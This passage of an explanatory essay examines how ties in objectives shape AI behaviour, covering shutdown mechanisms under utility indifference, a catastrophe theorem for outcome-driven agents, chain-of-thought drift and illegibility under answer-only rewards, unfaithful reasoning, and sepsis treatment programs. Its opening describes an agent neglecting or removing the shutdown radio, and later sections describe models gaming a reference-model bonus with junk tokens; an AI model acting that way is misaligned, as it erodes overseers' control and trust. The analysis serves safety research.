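A system that has no reason to prevent shutdown also has no reason to keep shutdown possible. Soares and colleagues treat this as an important weakness of utility indifference. Suppose the van's radio needs a new battery, and replacing it lowers the score by 0.1 points. In Armstrong's scheme, replacing the battery is worth 9.9 and neglecting it is worth 10, so the program lets the radio go dead. If the radio interferes slightly with the navigation, removing it might be worth 10.001, and the program will remove it. The radio is then one of Russell's neglected variables. Thornley's system also neglects the battery, because doing so scores higher however long the day is.

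Rewarding the program for being stopped would be a poor solution. If it received 0.2 points more than full compensation when it was stopped, it would gain by raising the chance of a stop from 10% to 100%. It might drive badly until the dispatcher stopped it.

A better reply is to reward the program for keeping the radio working, whether or not anyone uses it. If a working radio adds 0.2 points to every kind of day, replacing the battery gains 0.2 points and loses 0.1. This works in Armstrong's scheme because the bonus is part of N, and in Thornley's because the bonus improves days of every length. Neither system gains a reason to seek or avoid shutdown. But the bonus has to exceed the points lost to upkeep every time. The designers also have to go back to listing everything they care about, because the bonus must cover every way the dispatcher could lose control. A working radio is no use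 if a software update makes the program ignore it, or if the program hands the deliveries over to another program that has no radio.

People could also maintain the mechanism themselves. The system then only has to leave it alone, and even a slight disadvantage to tampering is enough to ensure that. This is a reasonable answer for a van that returns to the depot every night. It is less convincing for a system that can change its own equipment faster than people can inspect it, or that gains something from a change that happens to disable the mechanism.

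### A theorem about catastrophe that needs a tie-breaker

Most theorists can leave the tie-breaker unspecified because it doesn't affect the quantity they study, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) had to specify one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider very capable agents that pursue a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes and describes people's preferences imperfectly. They argue that such an agent will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer provides a very large amount of information about those preferences.

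In the simplest example, an outcome is either safe, with a true value of 1, or unsafe, with a true value of 0. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, but 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes. An agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random is safe 90% of the time, because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. A capable agent pursuing an objective unrelated to safety reaches the outcome it aims for, which is safe only 1% of the time.

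Let V be the lowest acceptable average value, s the share of outcomes that are safe, and a the probability that any particular outcome is attainable. The number of bits of information the objective must contain about people's preferences is at least

(1/a) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))].

The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to cover many alternatives. With V = 0.5, s = 0.01 and a = 0.000001, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The conclusion that the amount is prohibitive depends on much more extreme figures. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a software agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives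 no information about any other, but Marklund and colleagues extend it to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value.

Several policies may score equally well under the agent's objective, so Marklund and colleagues specify a rule they call "consequentialist tie-breaking". They number all the possible probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent takes the lowest-numbered distribution among those with the highest expected score. It compares the policies' own numbers only if several policies produce that distribution. The agent's choice of distribution therefore depends only on its objective and on which distributions are attainable. The proof needs this because it assumes that the attainable distributions reveal nothing about what people want, while which policy leads to which outcome may reveal a great deal.

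When an objective gives every outcome the same score, it contains no information about people's preferences. Every policy ties, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines what the agent does. Under consequentialist tie-breaking, the agent brings about the lowest-numbered attainable outcome, which is safe 1% of the time. If it instead took the lowest-numbered policy, it would choose without using any knowledge of its environment and be safe 90% of the time. It would then exceed the threshold of 0.5 with no information, and the theorem would be false.

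A different tie-breaker protects people only while the tie is exact. If the designer adds a random amount, at most a billionth, to each outcome's score, the ties disappear. An agent that maximises the score perfectly then aims for whichever attainable outcome received the largest addition, so it is again safe 1% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that is penalised for departing from the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment, much as developers keep a language model close to a reference model. They prove that if some of those policies turn out better than others, even an objective with very little information can improve on them when the penalty is strong enough. If the penalty and the score are weighted equally, random additions of a billionth would change the agent's probabilities by only about one part in a billion, and the agent would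 still be safe about 90% of the time.

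## Language models: what a reward for the answer leaves open

If an objective depends only on outcomes, all ways of reaching the same outcome tie. Developers often train language models this way on mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer, which earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

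Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and rewarded only for the answer. It can multiply in English or in Chinese, check the result six times, or write a line of nonsense halfway through, and it gets the same reward as long as it ends with 408. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with training on worked examples, where a model scores worse if its reasoning departs far from human language. A reward for the answer doesn't penalise such departures, so the language of the reasoning can drift.

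The wording of the reasoning can still affect the reward indirectly. If the model gets more answers right when it checks its work, checking earns more reward on average. Two styles of reasoning tie only if they lead to correct answers equally often, and researchers have to measure whether they do.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way without first showing it worked examples. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

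For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model and found that language consistency declined during training without it and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, so the two styles were tied or nearly tied there, but coding scores were slightly lower with the extra reward. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small-model experiment, in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero and a consistency reward restored it without lowering accuracy.

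DeepSeek's extra reward could have outweighed large differences in accuracy as well as breaking ties. If a correct answer earns 1, a mixed style that is right 80% of the time and uses 70% target-language words scores 1.5 on average. A consistent style that is right only 60% of the time scores 1.6, so training would favour it despite the 20-point drop in accuracy. The measured loss of accuracy was small, probably because consistent reasoning was already nearly as accurate.

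### Does mixing languages help?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, argue that mixing languages is a useful strategy rather than an accident. They compared Alibaba models on 500 mathematics problems. When the problems were in Chinese, a model trained on examples and human preferences switched languages in 8.8% of them. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model also trained with a reward for correct answers, switched in 77.4%. When the problems were in English, QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6%.

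They also followed a smaller model through its training. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. At the start, mixed responses scored 0.44 on average and single-language ones 0.28, so training reinforced the mixing, though this comparison doesn't show that mixing caused the better scores. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored slightly higher, 0.61 against 0.56, but the share of mixed responses still went on to reach 100%. By then so few responses used one language that the reversal could be chance.

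An intervention gives better evidence. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English words in its answers to Chinese prompts, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The researchers acknowledge that blocking words may itself do some harm.

They then tested single switches by comparing the model's answer with and without each one. In one set of 2,670 switches, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% hurt. So most switches were tied with not switching, and the rest gave a small net advantage. A reward for the answer can amplify an advantage that small, just as the van's program always drove at 120 to gain 0.07 percentage points.

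The measurements of language mixing don't all agree. DeepSeek introduced its language reward because R1-Zero mixed languages, but Li and colleagues found mixing in 10.9% of R1-Zero's responses to Chinese problems and 27.1% of R1's. They suggest the discrepancy may be because they always took the most probable token when generating responses.

### Unreadable reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on difficult science questions. Every reasoning model except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes produced unreadable reasoning before giving a readable answer. When Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning at the first unreadable passage and made it answer immediately, wrong answers increased by 36%. But across 100 attempts at each question, readability had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.061).

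The first result doesn't show that the gibberish was useful, because the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that followed. The second is roughly what we would expect from a tie, although the average combines questions on which readable reasoning did better with others on which it did worse.

Some of the gibberish came from how the model was hosted, not from training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test of R1 with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, no text scored above 5, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The first company had probably set the model up badly. Jose accepted this criticism in the comments but thought the results for QwQ might still hold.

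Training can also produce nonsense, as *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* showed with small models and school mathematics. The researchers made the models choose unlikely tokens more often during training and added an entropy bonus. In several runs, nonsense words multiplied while accuracy held steady or rose. The words interrupted sound calculations and didn't seem to contribute anything. Some of them, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds. Chance alone wouldn't produce that, so the starting model may already have been biased towards those words.

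In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a bonus for departing from its reference model. The model often solved the problem normally and then added a long string of repeated or random tokens, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks. The extra tokens earned the bonus without making the answer less likely to be correct.

Useless words can become more common because training makes every part of a successful text more likely, including words that didn't contribute to its success. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives this explanation for stray tokens that its model mostly ignored but kept producing.

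*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) gives the clearest example of a near-tie. It describes three training runs on multiple-choice questions about common sense, with the same reward but different random numbers. In one run, the answers shrank from 82 tokens to five or fewer within 15 steps. In another, answer length collapsed and later recovered, and in the third it never collapsed. Whether the model explained its answers depended on chance, and the reward hardly changed, with final accuracies between 67.9% and 70.3%.

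Some evidence suggests that stronger reasoning is harder to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* compared 12 models and found that weaker models were least able to use the reasoning of the best performers. But the models differ in many ways, and a strong one may skip steps that a weak one needs. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), an added reward made reasoning easier to check and preserved accuracy. If reasoning can be made readable without losing accuracy, unreadable reasoning at best scores equally well, so a tie is the more likely explanation for most gibberish. Mixing languages, however, does seem to help with some mathematics.

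### Eight correct answers, eight zeros

R1-Zero's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the program gives each one a reward r. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

A positive result makes every token in that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. Suppose six of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets 0.577 and each wrong one −1.732.

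All six correct answers get the same push, however the model wrote them. Suppose three of the eight answers mixed languages, and mixing doesn't affect correctness. If all three are correct, mixing gets a total push of 1.73. If one is wrong, the total is −0.58, and if two are wrong, it is −2.89. These totals average zero when weighted by how often they occur, but the model still drifts, as it would between any two tied actions with noisy rewards.

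If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard programs then set all eight results to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute nothing to the update, leaving only the penalty, if any, for departing from the reference model. Eight wrong answers have the same effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 problems that a model had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts.

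The model therefore learns nothing about which answer is best from a question with eight correct answers. Its behaviour on that question can still change, because updates from other questions alter parameters it uses for all questions, as in the Atari agents. If rewards on the other questions favour Chinese, the model may start to answer this one in Chinese too, and the change doesn't lower its reward as long as the answer stays correct.

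Tied groups become more common as a model improves. If it gets a question right half the time, all eight answers score the same in less than 1% of groups. That share rises to 66% if it gets the question right 95% of the time.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several ways to deal with tied groups. DAPO discards them and samples new ones. MT-GRPO, designed for training on several tasks at once, adjusts how much each task contributes, because some tasks produce far more tied groups than others. This substantially improved performance on the worst-performing task. RL-ZVP keeps the tied groups and uses the model's uncertainty about each token to decide how to adjust that token's probability.

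*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints from two training methods tended to perform worse when a larger share of questions produced tied groups with only wrong answers (r = −0.86). The lost training signal is not necessarily the cause, since a weaker model also fails more questions.

Discarding a group of correct answers leaves them tied. To learn from the group, the program needs some other reason to prefer one answer. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diversity:

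R = δR_acc + (1 − δ)R_div.

When all the answers are correct, the accuracy part is the same for each, and subtracting the average removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor 1 − δ:

Aᵢ = (R_div,i − mean of R_div) / standard deviation of R_div.

In a tied group, then, a diversity reward has as much influence at a weight of 0.001 as at 0.5. If four correct answers score 1.000 and four score 1.001, their normalised scores are −1 and 1. Some programs add a small constant to the denominator, but this makes much difference only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. A tiny secondary reward can therefore have a much larger effect in these groups than its designers expect, even if it is just noise.

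### Preference models and the missing "equal"

Software can't check whether a letter of condolence is any good. For such tasks developers train a reward model, which gives each text a score. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2:

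P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The two answers' probabilities of winning add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a verdict of "equal". Two answers with the same score each win half the time. Developers can count a verdict of "equal" as half a win for each answer, which pulls the scores together. But this gives the same result whether a hundred people all find the two answers equal or fifty prefer one and fifty prefer the other.

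Statisticians have extended the formula to allow ties. One version gives "equal" a weight, ν√(e^(r₁)e^(r₂)), alongside the two answers' weights, e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. With ν = 2, two answers with the same score tie 50% of the time and win 25% each. If one scores 2 points higher, it wins 53% of the time, ties 39% and loses 7%. ν is estimated from the data, and is large if people often call answers equal.

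DeepSeek instead left out pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. It had a language model judge each pair four times and kept the pair only if the average scores differed by more than 1. This removes unreliable labels, but also examples from which the reward model could learn that two different answers are equally good.

*RewardBench 2* tests how reward models score such answers. Its Ties section has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The first part of the score measures whether every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and the second measures whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 1.0. It passes both parts, because the gap of 3.6 between green and brown is larger than the spread of 0.4 between red and green. If green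 gets 2.0 instead, the order is still right, but the model fails the second part because the gap is now 1.0 and the spread is 3.0.

| Model | Ties score | Average over all six sections |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the model with the best average scored more than nine points below the table's best on Ties, so a model that is good at picking a single best answer won't necessarily treat several equally good answers evenly. Other researchers may miss this weakness if they skip the Ties section. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the benchmark but left that section out because it didn't fit the paper's evaluation setting.

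Even a small difference between these scores can have a large effect on a model trained with them. If red scores 0.4 higher than green, and β = 0.1 in the formula for the reference-model penalty, the odds of red over green rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

### Familiar wording as a tie-breaker

The annotators who compare answers also need a way to choose between equally good ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that annotators systematically favour familiar text. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to prefer the answer to which a "base" model, one not trained on preferences, assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are matched on correctness. A reward model that learned annotators' preferences perfectly would also learn this preference for familiar text.

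The formula for the reference-model penalty shows how that narrows a model's output. Suppose two answers are equally good, but familiarity adds α ln ρᵢ to the reward, where ρᵢ is the reference model's probability of the answer. Substituting this into the formula makes the new probabilities proportional to

ρᵢ^(1 + α/β).

Without the bias, α is 0 and a 60/40 split stays 60/40. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 4 and the split becomes about 84/16. Each person who made the comparisons may have only slightly preferred the familiar answer.

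*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that training on preferences reduced a model's variety, whereas training on examples preserved it. After preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA produced answers that all meant the same thing. That figure is hard to interpret because a factual question may have only one good answer. A story prompt has many, but models keep using the same few names. Besides familiarity to annotators, the training data can also explain this repetition. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

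Further training does not always make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models trained on examples could end up either less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the data.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. This brings out alternatives that the model can produce but would rarely give otherwise.

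### Telling indifference from bias

A user can also create a tie on purpose by asking a model to pick one of several options at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of such requests. In some cases the model strongly preferred one option, scoring it more than 14 units above the next, which made it over a million times as likely. Rounding error can't account for a gap of that size. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap, but the top option is still about 1,100 times as likely as the next.

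That preference may be for an option's content or for its place in the list. Researchers can separate the two by swapping the order. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 20% of the time when A comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses A 55% of the time, so its preference for A's content is only 5 points above an even split. Coming first raises an option's share 35 points above its own average. If the figures were 90% and 10%, the content would be tied, and the model would choose whichever option came first 90% of the time. In either case, a researcher who tested only the order with A first would see a strong preference for A.

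DeepSeek used the same idea when it built its preference data, randomly choosing which answer came first in each of the four judgements. But random assignment doesn't always balance the order. All four judgements have the same order for one pair in eight, and only three pairs in eight get two judgements in each order. Judging every pair twice in each order would remove a constant position bias.

Swapping can also reveal a preference for a word, such as "yes" or "no". Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, and gave plausible-sounding arguments each time. These questions have correct answers, so the models weren't choosing between equally good options. The arguments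 gave no sign of the bias, which appeared only when the researchers compared the two answers.

Swapping the positions of two options can show that position affects the model's choice, but not how large a difference in quality it can outweigh. A researcher can measure this by gradually improving the option in the less favoured position until the model chooses it. If a trivial improvement is enough, position was only breaking a tie. If the model still chooses the option in the favoured position when the other is clearly better, the bias is making it less accurate.

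## Sepsis treatment learned from survival alone

Researchers can test whether a language model chooses by position by swapping two answers and asking again. A program that learns treatment from hospital records has to compare different patients, because nobody can treat the same patient twice. Researchers have studied such programs most closely in sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, many patients need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. After decades of research, doctors still don't know how much fluid and vasopressor a particular patient should get.

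### How the AI Clinician chose its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built a program called the AI Clinician from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and urine output. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, called states. In each state, the AI Clinician could choose from 25 treatments, which combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. For both, the lowest level was no dose, and the other four were quartiles of the doses doctors had given.

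The reward was 100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and there were no other rewards. The researchers counted how often each treatment in each state had led to each other state, excluding treatments that doctors had rarely used in that state. They used these frequencies to calculate the action value of every remaining treatment, and the AI Clinician chose the treatment with the highest value in each state.

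The researchers built 500 versions of the treatment policy from different random samples of the records, kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units. They estimated its value there at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid than the doctors had given, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to its recommendations. That is weak evidence that the doses saved lives, because patients who got very different doses may have been sicker to begin with.

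### Why so many doses score alike

If a share s of patients survive after a treatment, the treatment's value is 100s − 100(1 − s), or 200s − 100, ignoring discounting. Survival of 90% is worth 80 points and survival of 91% is worth 82. Only survival counts, so a patient who goes home within a week adds the same 100 points as one who leaves after two months and needs dialysis for life. Two doses that differ only in their side effects therefore tie.

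A single dose also has little effect on whether the patient survives. A patient's record can contain about twenty steps, and a mistake that the next dose can correct barely changes the chance of survival.

Better choices also make less difference to the objective when the outcome is nearly certain, as in one-sided games of Go. Suppose a better dose multiplies a patient's odds of survival by 1.2. A patient with a 50% chance of survival gains 4.5 percentage points, while one with a 98% chance gains only 0.3 and one with a 5% chance gains 0.9.

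Discounting unintentionally breaks some of these ties. The AI Clinician multiplied later rewards by 0.99 per four-hour step. With 95% survival, the expected reward before discounting is 90, so a course that ends after ten steps is worth 90 × 0.99¹⁰, or 81.4, and one that ends after eleven is worth 80.6. Finishing one step sooner is worth as much as an extra 0.45 percentage points of survival. If two treatments have equal survival, the program selects the one it predicts will lead to an earlier end.

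### Half the states had several near-best treatments

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) suspected that a survival reward would make many treatments nearly equivalent, and measured how many were. They used records of 20,940 patients from the same Boston database, 2,883 of whom died in hospital, and kept the 750 states and 25 treatments. The reward was again 100 or −100, but they counted only deaths in hospital. On a critical care doctor's advice, they also changed the fluid levels so that the highest began at two litres.

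Their program produces a set-valued policy, which gives one or more treatments for each state and leaves the choice to the clinician or patient. Since people may choose any treatment in the set, Tang and colleagues judge the set by its worst member:

V(s) = min Q(s, a), over every treatment a in the set π(s).

The action value Q(s, a) assumes that people will also choose the worst member of every later set. If V*(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve in state s, the sets are acceptable when

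V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)

in every state. The margin ζ sets how much value the designers will give up for more choice. Tang and colleagues concentrated on a margin of 5%.

Listing every treatment within 5% of the best, assuming perfect decisions afterwards, would be simpler but would not limit the total loss to 5%. Later treatments are also chosen from such lists, so a patient could lose 5% of the remaining value at every step, leaving only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten steps. When the researchers tested this shortcut on a grid game with several equally short routes, the loss exceeded the limit even with margins below 4%.

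The algorithm first estimates V* by ordinary Q-learning. It then goes through the patients' records again to learn separate action values. Suppose a treatment leads to a state whose best value is 80, so the cutoff is 76. If the current estimates for three treatments there are 80, 77 and 70, the first two form the set. The algorithm then moves the value of the earlier treatment towards 0.99 × 77, using the lower of their two estimates, instead of 0.99 × 80. If no treatment reaches the cutoff, it uses the highest estimate. Allowing more choice later lowers the values of earlier treatments, so fewer of them can reach the cutoff.

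Tang and colleagues prove that this process reaches a unique answer if a patient can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. The sepsis problem meets neither condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. The estimates did level off, however, after a million replayed stays.

With the 5% margin, half the states had more than one treatment in their set. These were often similar doses, such as neighbouring levels of fluid. But very high doses of both drugs were also near-equivalent to no treatment. The researchers suggest that some patients are so ill that heavy treatment and no treatment lead to a similar outcome, much as nearly every move loses in a hopeless game of Go.

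The method makes this explanation hard to confirm. If the best value in a state is −40, the cutoff is −38, which is higher than any treatment's value. A set can therefore, in principle, hold several treatments only where the best value is positive, which corresponds roughly to a better than even chance of survival. So either the program overestimated these patients' chances or they weren't beyond help.

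The records could also create a false tie. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures. Suppose a high dose raises survival from 60% to 70% in the sicker half of a group and from 70% to 80% in the rest. If doctors give it only to the sicker half, the records show 70% survival both with and without the high dose, so the two options look tied even though the high dose improves survival in both halves.

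Healthier states had more treatments in their sets on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice matters less when a patient is stable, which is what a saturated objective would produce. But their margin also contributes, because it is proportional to the state's best value. It allows a loss of 4.5 points (2.25 percentage points of survival) in a state with a best value of 90, but only 1 point (half a percentage point) in a state with a best value of 20. Healthier states would therefore have larger sets even if treatments differed equally in every state. The researchers chose a proportional margin because they thought a loss that is acceptable in a healthy patient might be devastating in a sick one.

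The share of states with several near-best treatments also depends on how the designers score a death. If death scored 0 instead of −100, a state with 95% survival would have a value of 95, and the margin would allow a loss of 4.75 percentage points of survival instead of 2.25. More treatments would count as near-best, even though patients' chances of survival under each treatment would be the same.

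The researchers compared the estimated value of spreading decisions over the treatments in each set with that of always taking the single best treatment. One method gave 84.3 for spreading and 91.6 for the single best, a loss of 8%. A second gave 89.7 and 92.2, a loss of just under 3%. The patients' actual outcomes averaged 73.1. Ignoring discounting, the two losses correspond to about 3.7 and 1.3 extra deaths per hundred patients. If these estimates are right, the choice between nearly tied treatments sometimes matters a great deal. However, the estimates assume that the choice within each set is arbitrary. A doctor who knows something that the record omits might lose less or even do better than the single recommendation.

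### Hours of low blood pressure without treatment

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the program from its published description. They used the records of 5,366 patients, divided into one-hour steps. All the patients had received both drugs, and 40% died. In one patient, average arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mm Hg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, but the reconstruction advised neither fluid nor vasopressor.

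A near-tie could explain this. If the estimated chance of survival was about the same with and without treatment, estimation error would determine which option the system chose. This is only an inference, since Jeter and colleagues don't mention ties or report the action values for those hours. The explanation would be wrong if those values differed by much more than their likely error.

They attach more importance to how the original researchers evaluated the program. Importance sampling estimates a policy's value by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy. If a policy differs from the doctors' decisions in the hardest cases, those patients get almost no weight, and their deaths hardly count against it. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors.

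Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug policy got its score from the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician did not, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Even if Jeter and colleagues are right, biased evaluation mainly explains why a poor policy might look good. The AI Clinician's doses came from its action values, and the researchers used importance sampling only to compare and test finished policies. The bias could have led them to keep the wrong version, but it doesn't explain why a version withheld a drug at a particular hour.

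Jeter and colleagues also blame the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with a vasopressor within one step, so the record shows a normal pressure and a drug that seems unnecessary. Komorowski and colleagues admit that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise between the available data and the need to follow rapid changes. But the reconstruction used one-hour steps and still withheld treatment, so the longer steps can't have caused that failure.

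The lack of a short-term reward fits the tie explanation best. The program received no reward for restoring blood pressure, so treatment could score higher than no treatment only by improving survival. A reward for normal blood pressure would have broken the tie between treating and not treating.

Komorowski and colleagues answer that survival is what matters to patients, and that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. They point out that randomised trials found no difference in mortality between different blood pressure targets. These trials are better evidence of a real near-tie than hospital records, because they assigned patients to targets at random. Even if the average difference is zero, a target could still help some patients and harm others. If the targets do lead to equal survival, a program rewarded only for survival has no basis for choosing between them.

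The reply also objects that the example came from a different model, trained on a fraction of the data, and that one "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing. The doctors had left this patient's pressure at about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so there may have been a reason not recorded in the data. A later study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), found that doctors were giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid at 54% of the 29,089 moments it examined when pressure was below 55. A recommendation to leave low pressure untreated is therefore less unusual than it looks, although some of these patients may have been dying and no longer receiving active treatment.

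### The largest possible jump in dose

Doctors normally change vasopressor doses gradually. The body clears norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, within minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sudden increase can push blood pressure dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for sudden dose changes in a related program, which used a neural network to choose among 25 treatments. In 35% of 2,160 test patients, the program's advice went from no vasopressor to the highest level, or the reverse, in one step. The doctors had made a change that large in 2.6% of the patients.

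Near-ties could produce this pattern, because the program chooses the best treatment in each state separately. In some of the states that Tang and colleagues examined, no drug and a very high dose scored about the same. If a patient passes through several such states, small errors can favour one extreme and then, four hours later, the other. Jia and colleagues do not suggest this explanation, and two of their findings count against it.

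The first is the effect of the redesign, which gave the network the change from the previous dose as an extra input and penalised it in training for recommending the largest jump. The share of patients with such a jump fell to 7.9%. If the jumps had only settled ties, the program's estimated value should barely have changed, but it fell from 10.9 to 8.07. The doctors' value was 7.16, so about three quarters of the program's apparent advantage disappeared. Unless the estimates are wrong or the penalty also disturbed other decisions, many of the jumps scored clearly higher than gradual dosing.

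The program's reward also included more than survival. The system that Jia and colleagues adapted gained or lost points at each step as organ failure and blood lactate changed, then gained 15 points if the patient survived or lost 15 if the patient died. The points for organ failure and lactate would have given different scores to many treatments that tie on survival. A simpler explanation is that the smoothness of dosing was a neglected variable, like the speed of the van.

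Festor and colleagues tried a similar remedy on the AI Clinician itself. They defined four kinds of hazardous decision, including leaving very low blood pressure untreated and giving the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure was already high. The original program made three of the four kinds less often than the doctors did, with no significant difference in the fourth. They then retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision.

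| Who chose the treatment | Hazardous decisions among 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that they needed a penalty of 30 points, far more than it takes to break an exact tie. That equals 15 percentage points of survival on the original scale, yet most of the hazardous recommendations remained. If the full penalty applied to those recommendations, they were far from tied with the alternatives. But the effective penalty may have been much smaller if the retrained program still grouped patients into states. If only a tenth of the patients in a state had dangerously low blood pressure, the average penalty for giving no treatment there would have been 3 points.

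The program's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining. Unlike the fall in Jia and colleagues' experiment, this one is weak evidence of a change in survival, because the new reward subtracts points for hazardous decisions and would have lowered even an unchanged policy's score.

### Advice based on six patients

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, reproduced the AI Clinician using the original code and 20,090 admissions. They simulated what would happen to individual patients if doctors followed its advice. Each simulation started in a real patient's state, applied the recommended treatment, and drew the next state at random according to the transition frequencies in the training data. It continued until the model predicted the end of the stay or reached 20 steps. A clinician could then compare the simulated course with the patient's medical notes.

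One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had already stopped or greatly reduced both drugs, and she went home on the fifth day. The program recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a moderate dose of vasopressor, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

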